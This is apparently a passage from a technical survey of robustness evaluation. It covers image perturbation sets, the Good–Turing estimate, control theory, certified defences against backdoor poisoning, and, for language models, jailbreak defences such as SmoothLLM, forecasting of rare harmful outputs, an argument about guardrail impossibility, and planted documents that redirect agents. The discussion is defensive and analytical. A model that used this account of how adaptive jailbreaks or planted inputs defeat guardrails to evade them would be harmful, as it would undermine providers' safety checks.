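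More recently, Talluri reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case results for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. He also describes continual robust training, a 2025 method that updates a defence as new attacks appear instead of relying on the original defence to resist them. Its tests covered more than 100 combinations of attacks, all from a list fixed beforehand.

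### How the choice of held-out families limits the result

A model that fails on a held-out family is not robust to that family. Success is harder to interpret, because researchers chose the held-out families as well as the modelled ones. Kang and colleagues wanted fast attacks that could be optimised with gradients and worked on many kinds of image, so they left out patches stuck on physical objects, rotations found by brute-force search and images made by generative models. Doing well on their benchmark is some evidence of robustness to other changes of the kind they selected, but it does not give the probability that a model will withstand a change nobody has thought of.

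The two versions of ImageNet-UA allow a rough check of how much the selection of attacks matters. The next table splits the revised benchmark's eight core attacks into the four already in the 2019 version and the four added later, and shows each model's average accuracy on each group.

| Model | Four attacks from 2019 | Four later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 31.4% | 20.3% |
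| DINOv2 | 25.3% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 16.6% | 21.9% |

An evaluator with only the 2019 attacks would have ranked ViT-base first, but it comes last on the later attacks. Three models and eight attacks are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, but this example shows that a held-out average can depend heavily on which families were available when someone built the test.

Once a benchmark is published, its perturbation families are no longer unforeseen. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on the six attacks, and the revised version offers separate attacks for tuning. Developers can still keep the ideas that happen to score well on the published test, so later results may overstate how well robustness transfers to new families.

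### Estimating the share of failures of unseen types

If failures arrive as a random sample, an evaluator can estimate how often the next one will be of a new type. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

estimated share of unseen types = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of failures).

Suppose a company collects 400 independent failures of an image classifier and sorts them by cause. Most causes appear many times, but six appear only once. The estimated share of future failures with causes the company has not yet seen is 6/400, or about 1.5%.

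To see why this works, set aside one of the 400 failures and check whether its type appears among the other 399. For six of the failures it does not. If each failure takes a turn as the "next" one, a new type therefore turns up six times in 400. More formally, if type j makes up a share p_j of all failures, the expected share belonging to types unseen after n − 1 draws is

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1),

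which is exactly the expected number of types seen once in n draws, divided by n. The evaluator does not need to know how many types exist.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six such types, and its standard error is at least 0.6 percentage points. It also depends on how the evaluator defines a type. It falls to zero if the evaluator files all six unusual failures under "other spatial changes", a category that already has entries, and rises to 100% if the evaluator treats every failure as unique. The 1.5% is a share of failures, not of uses, and does not measure how much harm the unseen types would do.

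The formula also applies to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. It can estimate the chance that the next input will reach code that no earlier input has reached, provided the fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers instead build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the simple estimate may be wrong for them.

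Human testers can break the same assumption by sharing discoveries. If colleagues repeat every new exploit before the evaluator counts the failures, no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, however many types remain undiscovered. A benchmark's list of attacks can produce the opposite error. Each of the eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA appears once, so the formula would put the unseen share at 100%. That figure is meaningless because the researchers chose the attacks to differ from one another and did not sample them from a population of failures.

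An adaptive adversary violates the assumption most severely. If the company fixes every type of failure in its sample, all remaining failures are of unseen types, so their share rises from 1.5% to 100%. The total number of failures may fall sharply if the inputs stay the same. But an attacker who notices that the old methods no longer work will look for the remaining failures and exploit them as often as possible, and the 400 past failures cannot be used to bound how often that attacker will succeed.

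## Choosing the perturbation set and accounting for what it omits

An evaluator who cannot list every possible failure still has to choose which perturbations to consider. A set that is too small leaves out failures that matter, while one that is too large includes inputs whose correct answer has changed, so a model that keeps its old answer on them is wrong.

### Ways of choosing the set

Evaluators of image classifiers have mainly used five kinds of set.

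| Set | What it contains | What it leaves out | Ease of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every change up to a fixed size | Rotation, blur and other large but harmless changes | Easiest, since most proof methods assume it |
| Geometric transformations | Rotations and shifts within stated limits | Everything else, including slight noise added afterwards | Feasible with few parameters |
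| Perceptual ball | Changes that a neural network rates as small | Conspicuous changes that keep the label, such as stickers | Hard, since a second network defines the set |
| Projected displacement | Changes that do not move the image far towards other classes | Some harmless changes, such as heavy fog | Convex, but very large |
| Learned set | Changes that resemble collected examples | Disturbances missing from the data | Feasible, but only for generated images |

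A rotation has one parameter, so an evaluator can test every angle from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.1 with 601 images. A proof also has to cover the angles in between. If every rotated image in the range lies within an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from one of the 601, and the classifier is correct on all 601 with certified radii above 0.2, then it is correct at every angle in the range. Testing each angle at 61 horizontal and 61 vertical positions raises the number of images to over two million, so this method is practical only for a few parameters.

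Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim to include every change that people would not notice. They pass both images through a neural network, normalise the activations φ in its layers, and use the distance

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

In a study with online workers, this distance agreed well with human judgements of seven kinds of attack. Training against the perceptual ball gave 32.5% accuracy against a union of five other attacks on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Dai and colleagues noted that part of this gain comes from overlap between the perceptual ball and the tested attack families.

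The perceptual ball is not convex, so an attack can only approximate the projection back into it. The network that measures distance also has adversarial examples, so two images can look different to a person and still be close under this measure.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards other classes. For ImageNet they select 50 representative training images from each class. The *projected displacement* of a perturbation δ is the largest value of

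2⟨δ, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖²

over all selected images z with a different label from x, or zero if every value is negative. Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors value by value and adds the results. Moving x halfway to z gives a value of 1 for that z, and moving in the opposite direction gives a negative value.

They compared this measure with others on 150 common corruptions (30 types at five strengths), each applied to 5,000 images. An ℓ∞ threshold low enough to exclude real changes of class also excluded many kinds of noise and blur. Projected displacement separated most corruptions from class changes about as well as a leading perceptual measure, and it doesn't need a pretrained network. However, it was still large for severe weather and digital corruptions.

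The measure uses at most 49,950 directions for an image with 150,528 values. Changes along at least 100,578 independent directions therefore count as zero displacement, so the set allows them at any size within the limits on pixel values. Nothing guarantees that all of these changes keep the correct label.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet models on perturbations that satisfied both an ℓ∞ limit and a displacement limit. One model's accuracy rose from 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. They interpret the increases as a sign that the displacement limit removes unsafe perturbations. But removing any perturbations, safe or unsafe, can only raise true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Their notation applies the same limit, 16/255, to both measures, which excludes anything that moves more than about 3% of the way towards a selected image.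 They also ran AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ ball and then projected its results into the smaller set, so an attack designed for that set might find lower accuracies.

When nobody can write a formula for a disturbance, an evaluator can collect examples of it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model called a conditional variational autoencoder on perturbed data, including common corruptions and changes in lighting. The generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and the set is

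{ G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This turns a complicated disturbance into a ball of values for z, so methods such as randomized smoothing apply again. The paper also gives measures of how well the set fits the data. A certificate for this set covers the generator's images, which may differ from real ones. If the generator was trained on daytime shadows, the certificate gives no assurance about headlights at night.

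### When the ball contains a different correct answer

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it cannot be robust at this budget on images from two classes. An image's true class can change at smaller budgets. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

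They produced such images automatically by taking an MNIST digit, finding a training image of another class, aligning the two and changing the first towards the second. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | People changed the label, automatic examples | People changed the label, examples made by hand |
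|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the models tested was proven to have 87% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes the original label is right even where people see another digit.

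Robust training can make a network more likely to miss perturbations that change the correct label. On automatically generated examples with a perturbation size of 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while one trained against ℓ∞ attacks never did. The sample is small, but all the robust models did worse than the undefended one.

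A better distance measure could in principle avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Copying the label of the nearest labelled example would then classify every new image correctly.

A simple upper limit on a reasonable radius for the ball is half the ℓ2 distance between the two closest training images of different classes, which is 1.375 for CIFAR-10. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue that this limit is too large. For each image, they took its 3,072 nearest neighbours from each other class and found the closest weighted average of those neighbours. The smallest distance from any image to such an average was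 0.578. Most of the averages they inspected looked like blurred versions of the original image with no clearly recognisable object, so training a network to give them the original label adds incorrect labels to the data.

The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies just below this limit. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, changing 340 of the 1,024 pixels is enough to exceed it, counting one value per pixel. The ℓ∞ ball may still contain no blend, because reaching one may require changing some values by more than 8/255. The limit also comes from the single closest case. Of 450,000 pairs of an image and another class, only 132 produced a blend closer than 1.375, and adding those 132 blends to the training data had no measurable effect on accuracy.

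Kienitz and colleagues did find an effect when they used a separate limit for each image, which gave 26,608 blends. Training on these with the original labels raised accuracy from 52.1% to 60.0% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 63.8% to 60.7% under zoom blur and reduced it on ordinary test images too. The limit of 0.578 is therefore more useful as a reason to inspect the closest images than as a maximum budget for the whole dataset. For MNIST and a dataset of clothing images, the blends were farther away than half the distance between classes, so the simpler limit was stricter.

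### Bounding what a model leaves out

Control engineers face a similar problem, because their equations never describe a machine completely. For example, a cruise control adjusts the throttle based on the car's speed, and its designer may leave the flexing of the drive shaft out of the equations. A designer who can't describe the missing part exactly can try to bound its *gain*, the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal.

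The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in 1966, gives the condition. If two stable parts form a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. A loop with gain 4 therefore tolerates any stable unmodelled part with gain below 0.25. Suppose the missing part has gain 0.2. On each trip round the loop, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its previous size, so the total effect is at most

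1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the missing part has gain 0.25, the product of the gains is 1 and the sum grows without bound. For a linear loop with gain 4, some stable part with gain 0.25 makes the loop unstable, so we cannot raise the limit above 0.25 without knowing more about the missing part. Many parts with larger gains would be harmless, for example because they respond at frequencies where the loop's own gain is low.

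The set of allowed parts is still a ball, but it can include parts the designer never thought of. The designer needs only a bound on their gain, which engineers can estimate by driving the machine at many frequencies and comparing its response with the model's. Similarly, a classifier with a Lipschitz bound keeps its label under any disturbance that moves its internal features by less than a certified distance, whether the cause is fog or a sticker. But an evaluator cannot measure a bound on the disturbances in the same way, because an attacker can choose a new disturbance after the tests.

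Adaptive controllers show what can happen without such a bound. They adjust their own settings while running, and by 1980 engineers had proved several designs stable on the assumption that the model had the right form. Charles Rohrs and colleagues (1985) tested such controllers on a system whose model was

2/(s + 1),

where s is the usual variable for describing how a system responds over time. The simulated machine also contained a fast, well-damped part that the model omitted:

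229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller was meant to make the machine behave like 3/(s + 3), which takes a feedback setting of k = 1. According to the model, every positive k is stable. With the extra part, the behaviour of the loop depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

and stability requires 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, or k below about 17.

The controller kept changing k, even from a seemingly safe setting of 1, as long as its output differed from the target. A constant disturbance or a rapidly oscillating command could sustain that difference, and k then drifted upwards until the machine became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to parts of the adaptive algorithms with infinite gain, for which the small-gain theorem allows no unmodelled part. The earlier proofs were correct for the machines they described. Later designs limit the settings or stop adapting when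 the error is small.

### Info-gap decision theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* applies the idea of a tolerable radius to decisions in general. A planner starts with a best estimate ũ of some unknown quantity and considers sets U(h) around it that grow with h, the *horizon of uncertainty*. The robustness of an option q is

ĥ(q) = the largest h at which q still performs acceptably for every u in U(h).

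The theory ranks options by ĥ. Suppose that, in the worst case at horizon h, option A scores 100 − 40h and option B scores 80 − 10h. If the minimum acceptable score is 60, A tolerates a horizon of up to 1 and B tolerates up to 2, so B ranks higher. If the minimum is 90, A tolerates up to 0.25 and B is unacceptable even when the estimate is right. The ranking depends on the required level, as it does with robustness curves.

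Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, objects that the result is only local. The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet ĥ depends only on what happens between the estimate and the nearest failure. Suppose the estimated flood height is 3 metres, but the true height could be anywhere from 0 to 20. One barrier works only between 1 and 5 metres. Another works everywhere except between 4.5 and 4.6 metres. The first has a radius of 2 and the second a radius of 1.5, so the first is rated more robust even though it fails over most of the range.

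Ben-Haim replies that the horizon of uncertainty has no preset upper limit, so the analysis is not confined to a small neighbourhood. He also argues that planners often cannot name a credible worst case, and that it is then sensible to ask how wrong their best estimate could be. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not answer the flood example. The calculation stops at the first failure, however far the sets could grow. Nothing beyond that point affects the ranking, so a planner who knows the range should use that knowledge.

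The objection is weaker against an adversarial margin, because the centre of the ball is an actual image instead of a guess, and the nearest failure is the easiest for an attacker to reach if the norm reflects how hard each perturbation is to make. It is stronger when someone uses margins around test images to predict behaviour on quite different images, or when the norm is only a guess at what an attacker can do.

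### What a robustness claim should state

A reader can interpret a robustness figure only if the evaluator states the conditions behind it. For an invented traffic-sign classifier, a usable statement might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Required performance | The correct sign on 2,000 test photographs |
| Families | Independent pixel changes and rotation, including both together |
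| Size measures | ℓ∞ for pixel changes, degrees for rotation |
| Budgets | 2/255 and 10 degrees |
| Method | Attacks for the upper figure, certificates for the lower |
| Result and confidence | Robust accuracy between 61% and 70%, with a 95% sampling error of about 2 points on each figure |
| Check on labels | People relabelled 200 images from the edge of the set and found no changes |
| Known omissions | Stickers, fog, night-time photographs, and hardware other than the tested model |

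By the 3/n rule, the answer could still change in up to 1.5% of images drawn the same way as those in the label check. If the evaluator also has a random sample of failures that occurred in use, the estimated share of unseen failure types belongs under known omissions.

Current law requires much less detail. Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article sets no metrics or acceptable thresholds and leaves technical guidance to standards. The article does name some threats, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Article 13 comes closer to the list above by requiring instructions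 for use to describe the robustness level the provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. But neither article specifies a perturbation set, a budget or a test method.

The standards had not filled this gap when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed them in November 2025. The EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. A further part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was expected to include tests and metrics but was still under development and also covered only neural networks. According to their summary, the adopted document describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no evaluation could establish.

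Tamponi and colleagues propose that evaluators specify both "robustness of what" (the performance that must remain stable) and "robustness to what" (the perturbations). General standards would define shared terms, standards for each field would identify its main risks, and a public repository would collect tests as practice changes. A medical-imaging standard could require tests with different scanners and radiation doses, which a general standard would probably omit. The proposal would make robustness claims easier to compare, but developers might still tune their systems to the published tests, so providers would also need to report failures outside those tests.

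### Reporting a region instead of a radius

When an attacker can change several things, no single radius describes what the system tolerates. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, study attackers who alter training examples and may also alter the test input. They use four budgets:

- the number of training examples the attacker changes
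- the largest change to the features of each one, ε_f
- the largest change to each one's label
- the largest change to the test input, ε_te

The *robustness region* of an input is the set of all combinations of these budgets under which the prediction provably stays the same.

Their defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with added noise, and combines their predictions. A simplified version of their calculation shows how the budgets interact. If a sample contains s altered examples with unchanged labels, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the attacker can shift the expected vote for a label by at most

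2Φ( √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / (2σ) ) − 1.

Averaging this over the random value of s gives a bound on the total shift. Suppose there are two classes, each model trains on 100 examples drawn with replacement, σ is 0.5, and 90% of the expected vote goes to one label. The prediction is safe while the bound stays below 0.4. The table gives the largest share of training examples that the attacker can alter without breaking this guarantee.

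| Largest ℓ2 change to each altered example | Test image unchanged | Test image changed by up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61% | 1.13% |
| 1 | 0.77% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| No limit | 0.51% | 0.29% |

A developer could truthfully report that this system tolerates poisoning of 1.61% of its training data when each change is at most 0.5 and the attacker leaves the test image untouched. If the attacker can make changes of size 2 and also alter the test image by 0.25, the guaranteed share is less than a fifth as large.

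In the table, limiting each change to 2 raises the tolerable share only from 0.51% to 0.53%, so a defender gains almost nothing by arguing that larger changes are unrealistic. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST with their tighter calculation. The certified share was much larger when each change was at most 1, but by 2 it had fallen nearly to the value for unlimited changes. At that point the noise isn't worth using, because it adds little protection and lowers each model's accuracy. They recommend relying on random sampling of the training data alone when changes can be large.

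Reporting only a separate radius for each budget would not solve the problem, because a reader could easily assume that the radii hold at the same time. In the example, the system tolerates unlimited changes to 0.51% of the training examples, or a change of 0.52 to the test image. If an attacker does both, the bound on the shift rises to about 0.64 and the guarantee fails. With four budgets the whole region is hard to draw, but the developer can publish a few tables like this one and state which budgets are zero in each.

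## Language models and agents, where the perturbation set is open-ended

Changes to a prompt have no common measure of size, because someone can mistype a letter, swap a word, rewrite the whole request or attach a document.

### What a ball can mean for text

The simplest text ball counts *character substitutions*. It contains every prompt of the same length that differs from the original in at most k positions. With 95 printable characters, each position has 94 alternatives. A 100-character prompt therefore has

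C(100, 5) × 94⁵ = 75,287,520 × 7,339,040,224 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁷

variants with exactly five substitutions. Testing a million of them per second would take about 17,500 years.

Despite its size, this set leaves out ordinary rewording. "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my login, what now?" ask for the same help but differ at nearly every position. One extra space at the start also shifts every later character. Under *edit distance*, which also allows insertions and deletions, the extra space is a single change, but a paraphrase still needs dozens.

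The ball also includes changes that alter the correct answer. Changing one character turns "15 tablets" into "75 tablets", so a model that gives the same advice for both may be wrong.

Another option is to measure distance between word embeddings, so that the ball contains every sentence in which each replacement word is close enough to the word it replaces. However, embeddings learned from the contexts in which words appear can place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together. For paraphrases, the evaluator usually has only a model or a group of people to write them. The evaluator can therefore sample paraphrases but has no complete list to search or defined set for a proof to cover.

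### Sampling estimates checked against exact counts

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate failure rates with a sampling method called RoMA.

1. Draw random variants of an input, up to 1,000 for each sentence in their word-substitution test.
2. Record the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each variant.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transform them if they don't.
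4. Use the fitted distribution to calculate how often the runner-up would win.

Suppose that in a task with two labels, the runner-up's score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The runner-up wins if its score exceeds 0.5, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure rate is about 9 in 100,000. A thousand draws would probably contain no failures, so the estimate relies on the scores following a normal distribution even in the range where nobody has observed a score.

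Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a verification algorithm that computes the exact share of failing inputs. On six small synthetic networks, their results differed by at most one percentage point. On six other networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took at most 16 minutes.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the six synthetic networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. At such rates, counting failures in 10,000 random draws would usually also be accurate to within one percentage point. The comparison doesn't test RoMA on rare failures, which are the reason for fitting a distribution.

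They then applied the method to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, that were trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced random words with similar ones, the models kept the correct label for 97.18% and 96.60% of variants. The scores followed a normal distribution for only 81.60% and 75.07% of the sentences.

For typos, the scores were not normally distributed even after transformation. Levy and colleagues could check the estimates directly, because replacing a single letter produces few variants. Samples from 500 sentences gave 94.44% and 93.94%, and trying every replacement in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%. With five typos per sentence, there would be too many variants to try them all.

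### Certificates that depend on measurements

Randomized smoothing for images works with any classifier, but several certificates for language models also depend on properties of the model that an evaluator has to measure.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. The original certificate assumes that the adversarial part of a prompt never works once k or more of its characters have changed.

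Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters each. The attacks lost effectiveness gradually and never quite stopped working. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random changes was about

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In their example, the adversarial part takes up 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy. At least six of these changes fall in the adversarial part 97.8% of the time, so each copy blocks the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%. Under the formula, a majority vote over ten copies blocks the attack with probability above 99.9%.

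That last step requires the 5% limit to hold for each adversarial prompt, but the measured success rate is an average over many. Suppose one adversarial prompt in twenty survives every change and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but voting never stops the prompt that survives. The defence blocks 95% of the prompts, and an attacker who finds a surviving prompt can keep using it.

The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra advise measuring the curve again for each model and attack. Attacks that work through the meaning of the prompt tend to lose effectiveness more slowly. When the defence changes a block of consecutive characters instead of scattered ones, one of their fitted curves never falls below 4.3%, so no value of k could support an ε of 4%.

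Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, model word substitutions. Their certified radius is the number of words an attacker can replace without changing the majority answer. For each input they create 1,000 variants, keeping s randomly chosen words and replacing the others with near-synonyms. If the attacker has changed d of the n words, the chance that a variant keeps at least one changed word is

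Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

The proof treats all other variants as identical with and without the attack, so a label's share of the vote can change by at most Δ. Wang and colleagues tighten this limit to γΔ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and describes how stable the model's answers are when words change. If n is 20, s is 6, and the leading of two labels has 95% of the vote, the answer is safe while γΔ is below 0.45. The certified radius is then one word with γ = 1 and five words with γ = 0.5.

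The theorem does not supply γ. An evaluator can estimate it from substitutions already tried, but an attacker can look for words that sway the model more. The procedure departs from the proof in other ways too:

- A language model first removes the less important words, and the radius applies only to what remains. Changing the original text could alter which words it removes.
- The procedure counts votes only from the largest cluster of variants with similar meanings, whereas the formula limits the change in the vote over all variants.
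- A synonym looked up from a replaced word depends on that word, so an attack can affect variants that keep none of the changed words.

The published radii are therefore better read as estimates than guarantees. On ChatGPT-3.5 they average 1.58 words for a sentiment dataset, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also ran two standard attacks on the open model Vicuna. Even with the defence in place, the attacks succeeded on 27% to 41% of inputs.

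### Certificates for random changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) do not model an attacker in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They certify that a model's answer survives at least 90% of random changes that keep the meaning. One family of changes alters the prompt's format, and the other adds typos, invisible or look-alike characters, and markup.

They found that such changes often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction instead of cancelling out. To certify an answer, its lead over the alternatives must exceed

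average loss of lead + √(V / 0.1),

where V is the variance of the loss. Suppose that an answer leads by 4 points and random changes reduce the lead by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The required lead is 1.5 + 2.85 = 4.35, so the certificate fails. If a correction removed the average loss without affecting anything else, the required lead would be 2.85 and the answer would qualify.

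Zhou and colleagues fitted such a correction using original and perturbed prompts, without needing the correct answers. The table shows the average share of examples this formula certified on classification tasks.

| Model and family | Certified before correction | Certified after correction | Relative change in accuracy on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 7.9% | 17.4% | −4.9% |
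| Olmo-3-7B, format | 8.9% | 36.4% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 9.4% | 55.7% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 20.7% | 29.5% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 8.8% | 13.5% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 32.4% | 63.8% | −1.1% |

The evaluation used only tasks on which perturbations had already lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so results on typical tasks may be better. The average loss and its variance are estimated from sampled perturbations, and the estimates hold only if future perturbations follow the same distribution. Even then, up to 10% of variants may fail, and an attacker would choose from those.

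The large effect of random changes seems to conflict with Sutton and colleagues' finding that image classifiers withstand noise much larger than a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models' internal features in their tasks vary mainly along four or five directions, so random effects cancel less than they do across thousands of pixels.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

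A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in the larger set will be. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its probability still helps predict those of worse prompts.

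The method converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, which CLEVER also uses, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is one half in the following invented example.

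| Number of prompts | Forecast probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, although the trend in its results predicts serious problems later. Risk can also accumulate across prompts that are each unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

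In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole test, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

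A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a likely problem, but not to support a strict limit on the failure rate.

The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose one user in 50,000 writes in a style that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of including that style, and the ten highest scores among the other prompts may not reveal it. Jones and colleagues leave differences between the two distributions, and attackers who adapt, to later work. Their forecasts also concern a behaviour chosen in advance, whereas the Good–Turing estimate concerns types of failure nobody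 has yet seen.

### Adaptive attackers and Vassilev's impossibility argument

In 2025, researchers showed that many language-model defences were less robust than reported by adapting their attacks to each one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues that some attack will always get through. Vassilev's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presented the paper as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Guardrails* are the rules and filters that block what a provider's policy forbids.

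Vassilev starts from two premises. The first is that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because prompts can have any length and adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. The second is that a guardrail is a finite program that confirms a statement only if it can check a proof of that statement.

The argument then follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

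Suppose the guardrail could confirm the statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. It would output a prompt that no program this short can output, which is a contradiction. So when n is large, the guardrail cannot confirm the statement for any prompt.

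Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without identifying the shortest program that outputs it. A guardrail that blocks everything is useless, but no prompt evades it. No adversarial prompt evades a guardrail that accepts only 1,000 prompts that people have checked, either, and the theorem applies to both guardrails.

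To support his conclusion, a proof would have to show that no program can reliably tell forbidden prompts from allowed ones. Even then, a guardrail could prevent evasion by blocking everything it could not classify, though it would also refuse some harmless requests.

Vassilev also claims a version for real systems, which limit prompt length, but there the contradiction can disappear. The search program must contain the guardrail, so it is at least about as long as the guardrail's shortest description. A program can output any prompt by storing it, so n cannot usefully exceed the length of the longest prompt by much. If the guardrail's shortest description is much longer than the longest prompt, the search program is never shorter than n bits.

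This can easily happen in practice. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a prompt of a million tokens contains about 32 million bits. A filter with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, and it is unlikely that it could be compressed 500-fold to match the prompt's size.

The argument therefore does not rule out robustness on bounded sets. A program could in principle check all 5.5 × 10¹⁷ variants in the five-substitution example, and the image certificates in earlier sections cover far larger sets.

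Vassilev is right that nobody can test every prompt that fits in a large context window. He recommends searching constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails when one turns up, and preparing to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences, which is a better reason to follow this advice than the theorem is.

### Perturbations that agents meet

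An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Maloyan (2026) notes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that an agent's input comes from several sources and accumulates as the agent works. Each source adds its own perturbation families.

| Source | Possible changes | Problem for a simple budget |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Outdated, irrelevant or planted documents | One document can add thousands of characters |
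| Tool results | Errors, missing fields or new formats | One changed field can redirect the agent |
| Other agents' messages | Mistakes, omissions or false reports | Updating one model changes what the others read |
| Earlier steps | Lost instructions or accumulated errors | Individually small changes can add up |

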